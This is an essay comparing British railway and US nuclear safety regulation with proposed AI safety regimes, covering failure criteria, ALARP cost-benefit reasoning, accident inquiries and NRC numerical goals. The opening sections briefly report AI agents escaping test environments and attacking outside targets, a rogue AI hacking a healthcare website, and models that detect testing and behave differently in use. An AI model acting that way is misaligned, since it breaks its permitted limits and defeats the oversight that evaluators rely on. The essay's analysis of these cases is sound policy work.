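# Can Railway and Nuclear Safety Regulation Serve as a Model for AI? Agreed and Contested Harms

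## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

Railways, airlines and nuclear power stations can kill many people in a single accident, and most countries that have them run a safety regime for each. A safety regime is the laws, regulator, technical methods, reporting duties and investigations that together keep an industry's risk within set limits. Politicians, engineers and former employees of AI companies have proposed a similar regime for artificial intelligence. Their calls grew louder in autumn 2026, after reports that summer of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) escaping test environments and attacking outside targets.

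David Robinson argued for nuclear-style AI safeguards in an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic* on why he had left OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he wants leading AI laboratories to operate as the aviation and nuclear industries do, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an ordinary human error cannot end in disaster. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", and he thinks that method fails as the technology grows more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported OpenAI's reply that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside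 testers, and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

Robinson's quoted remarks are mostly about how a laboratory should run itself, whereas Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a law. In a statement of 10 September 2026, Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", certification of models before release, mandatory insurance, and criminal penalties for anyone who releases a model without a certificate. By the end of the month he was preparing a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the new agency would write safety rules and license both the training and the deployment of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The bill would also ban self-improving models until federal safeguards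 exist and the agency approves the activity.

Akhil Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from the nuclear industry. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science, October 2026), he describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. He considers government rules essential but thinks the firms could act sooner by policing themselves, as he says the nuclear industry did. American nuclear operators have a body for this, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Self-policing suits the present White House, where AI executives committed in late September to internal controls and outside reviewers in place of government rules. Self-policing also invites suspicion. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought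 the two companies were seeking to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

All three proposals focus mainly on catastrophe: rogue agents, human extinction, a city without water or power. People also object to biased decisions, false statements and offensive text from AI, and legislators have turned to the tools of safety regulation for these harms too. Railways come up less often in this debate than aircraft, though they have the same kind of safety regime and a longer record of accidents to learn from.

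### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Scholars were studying the nuclear comparison well before these proposals. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear experience. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded any that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or that made no recommendations for AI.

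The 43 works fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry and security between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this literature is about nuclear weapons, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that comparison has prevailed over all other analogies for AI. But deterrence and arms control are a separate subject from safety regulation, because a nuclear power station's regulator deals with an operator who wants a licence rather than with a rival state.

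Domestic safety regulation is the area relevant to Robinson's and Khanna's proposals. Hatz calls this area relatively new and finds its contributors "quite optimistic". They advise developers to set risk categories and acceptable thresholds in advance. They want one external oversight body, with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise, to follow a system through development, testing and deployment. Some look to nuclear liability law, which often places liability on the plant's operator, caps it, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

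The same literature lists many differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. It consists largely of software, which is harder to monitor than uranium. It changes faster than institutions respond, and private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Several of the works add that there is no consensus on AI's risks comparable to the one on nuclear risks that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

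Hatz argues that critics make too much of such differences, because an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, as when strategists adapt deterrence theory to AI. It can also show what will not work. Many scholars have asked whether the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, could be a template for AI, and most of their analyses stress its limits. Finally, some early plans for nuclear control were bold, which makes it easier to discuss bold plans for AI now.

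This is a fair defence of the analogy as an aid to thought. But Hatz included only works that drew lessons from the comparison, so her sample leans towards people who find it fruitful. The 43 works are therefore better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of how well it fits. Hatz also grants that close similarity matters when a policy is transferred directly from one domain to the other. Khanna's proposed licensing agency comes close to such a transfer, so it matters which differences between the domains would stop it from working.

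### Hazard, harm, risk and the rest

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an empty lifeguard's chair at a public swimming pool while children are in the deep end. The *harm* is the injury or loss itself, in this case at worst a drowning. A *failure criterion* is the rule that determines whether an event counts as a failure. An event can count as a failure even if it causes no harm. A careful pool manager, for example, might count every rescue, including those where the swimmer is unhurt.

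*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it is. Suppose that one visit in 10 million ends in a death and that the pool has 200,000 visits a year. The expected number of deaths is then 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. A *tolerability threshold* is the level of risk above which the authorities forbid an activity or require the operator to make it safer. If the town council sets the threshold at one death in 20 million visits, the pool's risk is twice the threshold, and the pool must add a lifeguard or close.

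The manager might answer the council with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The evidence for the pool would include staffing levels, water clarity and rescue drills. This safety case would cover ordinary sessions, but an after-dark party with an inflatable slide would need its own. Researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier models.

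A drowning is an *agreed harm*, meaning that nearly everyone affected recognises the particular case as a harm. Suppose the pool also reserves Sunday mornings for women. Some residents call this discrimination, while for others it is the only time in the week when they can swim. Both groups know the timetable and the attendance figures, and another year of figures would probably not resolve their disagreement. This is a *contested harm*, meaning that informed people's values lead them to disagree about whether the particular case is a harm. The residents may all oppose discrimination in general but disagree about whether the Sunday sessions are an instance of it. That disagreement matters because a failure criterion has to classify particular cases.

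### The parts of a safety regime

The details vary by industry and country, but a full safety regime has seven parts, which build on one another roughly in this order.

1. Define failure. The regulator and the industry settle on a failure criterion, such as a train collision or a melted reactor core.
2. Find hazards. Engineers work back from the failure to the conditions that could produce it. A train that passes a red signal and stops in time has hurt nobody, but it has exposed a hazard.
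3. Set a threshold. Somebody has to say how much risk is tolerable, since no railway or reactor has none.
4. Demonstrate safety. The burden lies on the operator. In nuclear licensing, as the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* puts it, operators must show that they will adequately control the risks of their lifetime operations. Hatz reports that Wasil and colleagues want the same principle for AI, under the name "affirmative safety".
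5. Inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which approves commercial nuclear plants, also monitors their safety afterwards. Khanna's bill would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and they would report straight to the new agency.
6. Report incidents. Operators tell the regulator about accidents and near-misses. One of the works in Hatz's review, by Ortega, advises AI developers to decide ahead of time which events they will have to report.
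7. Investigate. Investigators work out why an accident happened, and their findings go back into the list of hazards and the rules.

Most of this depends on the first part. An operator cannot demonstrate that failures will be rare until someone has defined failure. A duty to report needs a rule for what is reportable, and an investigator needs an event to start from. An inspector can still check that a laboratory keeps its logs and restricts access to its models without deciding what counts as a biased answer. But because so much else depends on the first part, "potentially ambiguous safety goals" are an especially important difficulty. Hatz mentions them only in passing, in a parenthesis on the regulatory challenges peculiar to AI that also lists the opacity of the models, the power of the technology companies and the sensitivity of the information.

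Robinson wrote that the industry has failed even to define "alignment", its term for training AI to respect human values, which is a gap in the first part of the sequence. He also wrote that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them and may behave differently once they are in use. That undermines the fourth part, even if everyone agrees on what failure means. Inspectors of a reactor's pressure vessel don't face this problem, because the vessel's strength doesn't depend on whether someone is inspecting it.

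### The claim under test, and four questions

Railway and nuclear regulation relies on wide agreement about what counts as failure, and there is no such agreement about many AI harms. The doubt about the comparison is therefore that methods that work on trains and reactors will not work on those harms, however skilfully engineers apply them.

The premise that people agree about railway and nuclear harms but disagree about AI harms could be wrong in either part. Railways and nuclear power also involve value disputes, and people who agree that a meltdown is a disaster have fought for decades over whether to build reactors. Some AI harms are hardly in dispute. Bhardwaj mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and few people would likely defend that as a matter of values.

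The word "agreement" is also too broad for the test because it covers four separate questions: what counts as failure, how likely failure is, how much risk is tolerable, and who decides. People may agree on one of these for a given industry and disagree on another.

The dispute over human extinction shows why it helps to separate disagreement about whether an outcome is a failure from disagreement about how likely it is. Khanna repeated an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, while Japan Today reports that President Trump calls the criticism that AI is dangerous a "hoax". Presumably both would count extinction as a failure, but they disagree about its likelihood. Evidence can in principle change people's minds about that, however poor it is now. The lack of consensus on AI risk, which is on Hatz's list of differences, may be partly a disagreement about likelihood. Governments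 responded to the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, so nobody had to estimate whether it could destroy a city.

Robinson's dispute with OpenAI looks more like a disagreement about tolerable risk. The company answered with a list of improvements rather than a defense of its escaped agents. Robinson charged that it took less care than he believes the stakes require. Two people can share a failure criterion and even an estimate of the odds and still disagree about how much risk is tolerable, for example because one profits from the activity and the other only bears the danger.

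Current proposals differ widely on who should decide. Khanna would give the decision to a federal agency, and Bhardwaj would have the companies start without waiting for one. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, rejects an approval regime and would rely on product liability, which leaves much to the courts after harm has occurred, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a new commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He favours several members over a single head, suggesting five, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. He would also like the commission to be independent of the president, as Congress designed the NRC to be, but he doubts that recent Supreme Court decisions still allow this.

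Agreement about failure does not settle this last question. Nobody defends a nuclear meltdown, yet ProPublica describes aggressive attacks on the NRC by the Trump administration, including the dismissal of a commissioner. The question matters even more when the harm is contested. A council can use drowning statistics to set the number of lifeguards, and its decision can be more or less right. When it rules on the women's hour, it is choosing between residents' values, and those who lose have reason to ask why the council got to choose.

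## British railways: accident inquiries and the price of a life saved

Everyone agrees that a train collision is a failure, so Britain's railways are a good test of how much such agreement can settle. Victorian companies still had to decide which brakes to fit, and the state still had to decide whose deaths to investigate. A modern railway must also decide how much to spend on preventing a death, which the industry has argued about openly since the 1980s.

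### Inspectors who could only recommend

The first commercial passenger service opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and government inspectors followed ten years later. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* allowed the Board of Trade, then the government department responsible for railways, to appoint people to inspect the lines and to demand figures from every company on accidents "attended with personal Injury" (text from vLex). The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* required companies to report any accident that seriously injured a member of the public within 48 hours.

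Formal powers to investigate train accidents came in 1871, according to *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), a history by the present regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). The list of reportable events in the Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* is a failure criterion in the full sense, because it includes any collision involving a passenger train, even one that hurts nobody.

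The early criteria, however, left out accidents to railway staff that did not endanger the public. Official figures for 1841, reproduced on The Peel Web, list 28 deaths in such accidents, compared with 24 in accidents that endangered the public through no fault of the passengers. The staff figure was incomplete because the Board of Trade had not asked companies to report accidents "not of a public nature". In 1874, 788 railway workers were killed, yet inspectors did not gain the power to investigate accidents to staff until 1900. ORR quotes David Keay, who was its deputy chief inspector when it quoted him, as saying that people in the 1880s accepted such deaths as an inevitable consequence of running a railway.

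Presumably no Victorian doubted that a shunter crushed between two wagons had been harmed, but his death did not count as a failure of the railway the way a passenger's did. So even here, people who agreed about what was harmful did not automatically agree about which harms the regime should cover.

### Armagh, 1889

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train with about 940 people aboard, many of them Sunday school children, stalled near the top of a steep climb outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. James Elliott, the railway company clerk in charge of the train, decided to take it forward in two parts. The crew uncoupled the front five vehicles and left the other ten on the slope, held by a hand brake and stones behind some of the wheels. As the driver tried to start, the front part rolled back slightly and bumped the rear part. The ten vehicles ran a mile and a half down the hill, reached perhaps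 40 miles an hour, and hit the next passenger train.

Major-General Hutchinson investigated the accident for the Board of Trade and reported on 8 July. By then 78 people had died, according to the transcription of his report in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002). ORR's *The story of HMRI* (2022) gives the toll as 80 dead and 260 injured. Hutchinson repeated the climb with a similar train and found that the hand brake could hold ten vehicles even when the front part of the train bumped them. He concluded that either the guard had not applied the brake properly or a passenger had meddled with it, and held Elliott most responsible for the collision.

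The train had a continuous brake, which the driver could apply along its whole length, but it worked by creating a vacuum in a pipe. When the crew parted the pipe to divide the train, the rear vehicles lost that brake altogether. In an automatic brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so they come on if the pipe is parted. Hutchinson wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision.

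The signalling made the crash worse. The company kept trains apart by time, and the second train had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the first. Under the *block system*, a signalman lets a train into a section of line only after the previous one has left it. With that system, the second train would still have been standing at the platform, and Hutchinson thought the impact would have been much less serious.

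The Board of Trade had known about these remedies for years. On 30 August 1877 it sent the companies a circular urging them to settle on a suitable brake without further delay. In 1878 Hutchinson investigated another collision on the same company's line, which also happened after a train had separated. He told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it, but the company was still using the old brake eleven years later.

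It was not the only laggard. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, the MP Francis Channing gave figures on 18 June 1889 that Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, accepted as substantially correct. In England 18 per cent of rolling stock had no continuous brake, and another 22 per cent had one that did not meet the Board's conditions. In Scotland 40 per cent had none. Hansard also records a question on 15 July in which another MP, T. W. Russell, said the Great Northern used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles.

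Until then the Board had relied mainly on embarrassment. Companies had to file public returns on accidents, signalling and brakes, which an MP in Hansard's *Bill 97 second reading* called "the method of publicity". It had some effect, since about 60 per cent of English stock complied by 1889. The Brighton company even published a count of how often automatic brakes had prevented serious accidents on its line. Inspectors and the better companies therefore agreed on the remedy long before the law required it, largely because of the inquiries. Inspectors had repeatedly recommended automatic brakes in their reports on many hundreds of accidents. Each report dealt with a particular crash, and it is harder to dispute that a certain brake would have stopped a certain train than to dispute a general claim about safety.

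Armagh added little to this engineering knowledge, but it made compulsion politically possible. Hicks Beach told the Commons that he would consider a bill that session if Hutchinson blamed the lack of an automatic brake, and Hutchinson did. In August Hicks Beach asked for power over "recalcitrant railway companies", according to Hansard. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the collision and twelve years to the day after the circular.

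Under the Act the Board could order a company to adopt the block system, to interlock its points and signals so that a signalman could not set them in conflict, and to fit continuous brakes on all passenger trains. The brakes had to act instantly on every vehicle, apply themselves if the connection failed, and be in daily use. Companies could raise new debt to pay for the work. In *A runaway disaster*, McNally quotes a railway history's verdict that the companies complied "with an ill grace and some shuffling", after which serious accidents from inadequate braking ceased.

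The railway workers did less well. Hicks Beach's first bill that session had also covered wagon couplings, because men died every year going between wagons to fasten them. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in July that he had met "very large and persistent opposition", and he dropped the clause to save the rest. One MP blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. Nobody disputed the deaths, but the wagon owners would have had to pay for new couplings, and they had enough support in Parliament to block the clause.

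The MP John Brunner welcomed public pressure on railway managers but objected to officials choosing the form of carriages, couplings and brakes. He thought everyone would be safer if those who understood such things best made the decisions. The evidence on brakes was against him, since leaving the choice to the companies for the previous twelve years had resulted in two-fifths of English stock being below standard. But a law that prescribes equipment can go out of date, as another MP noted in the same debate when he asked for powers that would cover future inventions. Modern British law has moved some way towards Brunner's position on the choice of equipment, while placing a much heavier legal duty on the companies.

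### What "reasonably practicable" means

British safety law now mostly sets goals. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". This is essentially the same as reducing them to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, according to ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025). (Radiation protection has a similar principle, ALARA, with "achievable" in place of "practicable".) The company that creates the risk must decide which measures satisfy the duty and be able to defend its decision.

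The railway Safety Case Regulations of 1994 made companies write that defence down. Every operator of trains, stations or track had to prepare a safety case and have it accepted. The safety case had to show that the operator had the resources, capability and commitment to follow safe practices at all times. New regulations, called ROGS, replaced this system in 2006. A company must now run a safety management system, meaning its standing arrangements for finding and controlling risks, and obtain a certificate or authorisation from ORR based on that system.

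The ALARP test is older than any of these rules. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a safety measure only if he can show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

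Under *Edwards*, the company must adopt a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would rule that measure out. The company also bears the burden of proof.

Most decisions never reach the arithmetic, because ORR expects companies to start from established good practice and agreed standards. If a case is new or complicated, they can go on to a calculation:

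1. Estimate the risk. RSSB, the industry's safety and standards body, maintains a model built on past accidents that gives the likelihood and consequences of each type of event.
2. Convert injuries into a fraction of a death. The regulator and the industry use an index called Fatalities and Weighted Injuries, which Hines (2025), in *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025*, describes as a single measure weighted by severity. By long-standing convention, ten major injuries count as one death, as do 200 of the less serious injuries that companies must report.
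3. Put a price on the result, using the *value of preventing a fatality*.
4. Compare that sum with the cost of the measure, and ask whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

The value of preventing a fatality is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not on what anyone's life is worth. If a million passengers would each pay £2 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The official figure has been a little over £2 million in the 2020s, and RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* records a further revision in the winter of 2025–26.

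Suppose a device costs £30 million and averts 0.1 deaths a year for 25 years, which is 2.5 deaths at £12 million each. If the official value of averting a death is between £2 million and £2.5 million, the device costs roughly five or six times the benefit and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The legal test is less clear, because the court in *Edwards* gave no number for "gross". In evidence to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested a multiple of two where the risk to the public was low, three for workers, and ten where the risk to the public was high. A railway could refuse the device at a multiple of three but would have to buy it at ten. The choice of multiple is still unsettled in the industry. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for ORR and for Network Rail, which owns most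 of the track, has an appendix on these factors.

The injury weights can matter as much as the multiple. If the same device also prevented one major injury a year, the 25 injuries would count as another 2.5 deaths. The cost per death-equivalent would halve to £6 million, about two and a half to three times the official value, and the railway would have a much weaker case for refusing. Counting ten major injuries as one death is a value judgment rather than an engineering fact, and someone who had lost a leg might reasonably want a different weight.

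The industry has also questioned whether one value suits every death. RSSB's *The Value of Preventing a Fatality, Phase 1 (T430)* (2006) examined whether people view all railway deaths in the same way and, if not, what range of values to consider. People might, for example, view the death of a passenger, who has no control over the train, differently from that of a trespasser, who has chosen to be on the line.

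In its 2025 review, ORR found that most companies tested whether a measure was reasonably practicable, but did not do so consistently. ORR does not routinely check individual decisions. It has reason to care about cost as well as risk, because government funding of £12.5 billion supplied just under half of the operational railway's income in 2023–24. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026) reported that the industry had begun to strengthen its methods, with new guidance and better analytical tools.

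### The dispute over automatic train protection

*Automatic train protection* (ATP), which could have prevented several fatal crashes, was the hardest test of this reasoning. ATP supervises a train's speed continuously and forces the train to stop at a red signal. European railways had begun to introduce it by the 1980s. British trains had only a warning system, and a driver could acknowledge the warning and carry on through the signal.

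The argument in Britain began with a crash that Automatic Train Protection (ATP) would not have prevented. On 12 December 1988 a train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction, in London, and 35 people died. A technician had left an old wire loose in a relay room, and the wire made a signal show green when the line ahead was occupied. ATP relies on the signalling to detect whether the line is clear, so it would have let the train through. Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry, still pressed British Rail to install ATP across the network, because drivers passing red signals were a known danger.

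British Rail began two trials of Automatic Train Protection (ATP) in the early 1990s, on the Great Western main line and the Chiltern lines. ATP proved expensive and complex. The most often quoted estimate from the mid-1990s was that it would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, several times the value the industry then put on preventing one. Based on those figures, British Rail and Railtrack, the company that took over the track, advised against fitting ATP nationally, and ministers accepted the advice. Railtrack developed a cheaper alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but it checks speed only at particular points on the track.

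Then two trains passed red signals on the Great Western main line. Seven people died at Southall in 1997 and 31 at Ladbroke Grove in October 1999. The Southall express carried ATP equipment from the trial, but the equipment was switched off.

The chairmen of the two inquiries published a joint report on train protection, which Rail Engineer's *From Blame to Better Understanding* summarises. They supported installing TPWS rapidly but warned that it would "still permit a proportion of ATP-preventable accidents to occur". They regarded TPWS as a stopgap until a European system with full ATP functions arrived, from about 2008.

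ORR credits the Ladbroke Grove inquiry with the legal requirement for TPWS. This is at best half right, because ministers had made the regulations in August 1999, two months before the crash, and the joint report endorsed a programme already under way. As at Armagh, the inquiry put its authority behind a remedy that engineers had already developed. Unlike Hutchinson, though, the chairmen endorsed the cheaper of two known remedies and said plainly that it was the worse one.

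Everyone in this dispute agreed that Ladbroke Grove was a disaster, and nobody seriously doubted that ATP would prevent most collisions of that kind. They disagreed about whether preventing them was worth the price. This was hard to judge because the deaths were so unevenly spread. Rail Engineer counts 54 deaths over about thirty years from drivers passing red signals, fewer than two a year on average, but 38 of them came in the two Great Western crashes. A perfect system would therefore have saved few lives in most years and dozens in one or two.

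A defender of the decision can argue that a railway with a limited budget saves more people by spending it where each death costs less to prevent. That argument is strong if the money does go to other safety measures. A critic can answer that the calculation treats 31 deaths in one collision and fire the same as 31 deaths in separate accidents at footpath crossings, and that passengers see them differently. More statistics would not settle this disagreement, which is about how much risk is tolerable and whether deaths in a catastrophe should carry extra weight.

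The cheaper system has done better than its critics expected. Engineers improved its performance at high speed, and Rail Engineer calls the control of this risk since 2000 a major success. Drivers can still defeat it by resetting the equipment and driving on. The European system has arrived much more slowly than the chairmen expected, and in June 2026 the chief accident investigator wrote that universal ATP in Britain was still "a very long way off".

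### Investigation without blame

That investigator was Andrew Hall, head of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, had recommended an independent body to investigate accidents, and RAIB began work in October 2005. It investigates to prevent further accidents and does not apportion blame or liability.

Hutchinson's report both set out the "degree of culpability" of each employee and considered how to prevent another crash. Elliott was tried for manslaughter. The first jury could not agree, and a second acquitted him. Witnesses who could be prosecuted have good reason to say as little as possible, and an investigator who has found a culprit may stop looking for other causes. After a driver passed a red signal at Purley in 1989, the prevailing view was that he alone was responsible, and he went to prison. The Court of Appeal did not overturn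 his conviction until 2007, when it noted that "something about the infrastructure of this particular junction" had led drivers into error.

Britain now gives the two jobs to different bodies. RAIB looks for causes and keeps its witness statements confidential unless a court orders otherwise. ORR and the police deal with offences, using evidence they gather themselves. Criminal prosecutions continue under this arrangement. Hines, the chief inspector at ORR, reports three completed in 2024–25, two of them over the deaths of track workers. RAIB also reports what individuals did. When a train left Norwood Junction in July 2025 dragging a wheelchair ramp, RAIB named the driver's use of a mobile phone as one cause. But it usually looks for earlier causes as well. At Ickenham, on the London Underground, a train killed a passenger who had fallen onto the track. RAIB found that cables filled the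 space under the platform where the passenger might have sheltered, and that London Underground was not following its own standards for such spaces.

RAIB must investigate serious accidents, which include any collision or derailment that kills one person or seriously injures five. It must also investigate events that could have become serious accidents in slightly different circumstances. According to RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), it received 488 notifications in 2025 and made 54 preliminary examinations, of which 16 led to full investigations and eight to shorter safety digests. From 2021 to 2025 it carried out 104 investigations and digests. Only seven were about collisions between trains and ten about derailments, while 24 were about staff and moving trains.

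The wider record is good. ORR's *Rail safety* counts 14 deaths of passengers and other members of the public across main lines, the Underground and trams in the year to March 2025, three more than the year before. Two workers also died. But Hall writes that serious accidents are rare enough that their timing looks random, so a year without one is not necessarily a safe year.

Like the Victorian inspectors, RAIB can only make recommendations, although the law now gives them more weight. Most go to ORR, which must make sure that companies consider them and act where necessary. Companies must report what they have done or intend to do. Of the 219 recommendations that RAIB made from 2021 to 2025, ORR or another public body had closed 56.2 per cent by the end of 2025. Another 29.7 per cent were open, 13.2 per cent were awaiting a response, and 0.9 per cent had received an inadequate one. Some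 of these roughly 96 unfinished recommendations were only months old. For recommendations made between 2020 and 2024, the closed share is 67.9 per cent.

Delay in acting on recommendations can matter. In 2022 a train nearly overturned at Spital Junction, near Peterborough, after its driver misread the signals and took a turn at two to three times the permitted speed. Almost the same thing happened there in 2023. Recommendations from both investigations were still open when another train took a junction too fast at Grantham in February 2025. Two more incidents followed that year, one also at Grantham. Hall wrote to ORR that the railway was relying completely on drivers to react correctly, which is the weakness ATP removes.

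ORR may also close a recommendation when a company justifies taking no action, which can leave the risk in place. In 2021 two passenger trains collided at Salisbury Tunnel Junction after one of them slid past a red signal. A newer design instruction makes TPWS more effective for trains that approach a signal at higher speeds, but Network Rail had not applied it to existing equipment, and RAIB asked it to reconsider. Network Rail replied that a national programme would not be reasonably practicable, though it does apply the instruction when it renews signalling. It also recalculated the position of the equipment at the Salisbury signal and found that the position was the best available. ORR obtained further evidence on the cost-benefit analysis and closed the recommendation, but RAIB still lists the underlying risk as a concern.

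## Nuclear power in the United States: numerical accident goals and the dispute over low doses

British railways decide how safe is safe enough one measure at a time, by comparing the cost of a device with the deaths it would prevent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to set a standard for a whole nuclear plant. In 1986 it published goals for how much risk a plant may add to its neighbours' lives. These goals concern accidents, above all a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts. A separate rule covers the small doses of radiation that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop that rule.

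### A tenth of one per cent

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. For two decades, regulators imagined certain severe accidents, made cautious assumptions about each, and required several layers of protection, such as a containment building around the reactor. In the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, Hossein Nourbakhsh writes that this approach did not measure how much risk remained.

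Pressure for numerical safety goals grew after the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment held and very little radiation reached the public. The president's commission on the accident told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, produced a trial set of goals in 1980. Nourbakhsh calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task".

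The committee's choices support his point. It compared nuclear power with coal, using an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. On that scale, the 31 deaths at Ladbroke Grove would count as about 62, whereas 31 deaths in separate accidents would count as 31. The committee had no formula for deriving such a weight, and the British argument over train protection was partly about whether to add one.

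The final goals, which the Commission adopted in August 1986 after a two-year trial of an earlier version, contain no such weight. Their first two principles are that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and that its risk to society should be no greater than that from competing ways of generating electricity. The Commission then defined "no significant risk" as adding at most 0.1 per cent to the risks that people nearby already face.

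- *Accidental death.* In the 1980s, roughly 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year. A tenth of one per cent of 0.0005 is 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million a year. This applies to the average person living within a mile of the plant, where a large release of radiation could kill quickly.
- *Fatal cancer.* Roughly 2 Americans in 1,000 died of cancer each year. A tenth of one per cent of 0.002 is 0.000002, or 2 in a million a year. This applies to people within ten miles.

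If 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 100 of them will die of cancer in an ordinary year. The goal allows the plant to add 0.1 deaths a year, or one every ten years.

The Commission thought 0.1 per cent low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry. It added that a somewhat higher figure would not necessarily be significant, so it did not regard the number as an exact threshold for safety. The goal is tied to the risk of other accidents, and by 2023 the American rate of accidental death had passed 6 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the formula would have the odd effect of letting a reactor impose more risk because more people were dying of fentanyl. In practice, engineers still use 5 in 10 million.

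Both figures describe the risk to one person, so a plant near 500 people and a plant near 500,000 face the same limits, even though an accident at the second could kill far more. The figures also count only deaths, leaving out other harms much as Victorian railway inspectors left out the shunters. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, caused few if any deaths from radiation but drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, and a similar accident would barely count against either goal. The 1980 committee had discussed the loss of farmland or an aquifer as a separate measure but proposed no limit. The Commission's policy lists evacuation and contaminated property as reasons to prevent core damage, but it sets no limit on them either.

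### Working limits on the reactor itself

To calculate a neighbour's risk of death, an analyst needs to know about the weather, the speed of an evacuation and the effects of radiation on the body. Engineers therefore use limits that depend more on the plant than on its surroundings. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The Commission left this figure out of the 1986 policy but in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". Containment should fail in no more than one core melt in ten. Multiplying the two gives one release in 100,000 years of operation. The NRC has used the same limit since the late 1990s for a *large early release*, one big enough and soon enough to kill people before they can leave.

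At the limit of one large early release in 100,000 years, a plant meets the goal of 5 in 10 million if the average person within a mile has no more than a 5 per cent chance of dying quickly from the release. At the limit of one core damage accident in 10,000 years, it meets the cancer goal if the average person within ten miles has no more than a 2 per cent chance of a fatal cancer as a result.

Failure was hard to define even when people agreed on the disaster to be prevented. The 1986 policy included a guideline that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years, but did not define the term precisely. The NRC's staff spent several years trying to define it. By 1993 they had found that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the Commission let them stop.

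These figures are goals for judging whether the NRC's regulations as a whole are good enough, not legal limits on particular plants. The NRC presumes that a plant is safe enough to run if it complies with the detailed regulations. In 1990 the Commission decided that the uncertainties were still too large to use the numbers as licensing standards.

### An event tree for a power cut

The estimates come from *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines the probabilities of the failures that lead to an accident. The analyst starts with a first fault and traces what follows if each safeguard in turn works or fails. These branching possibilities form an *event tree*.

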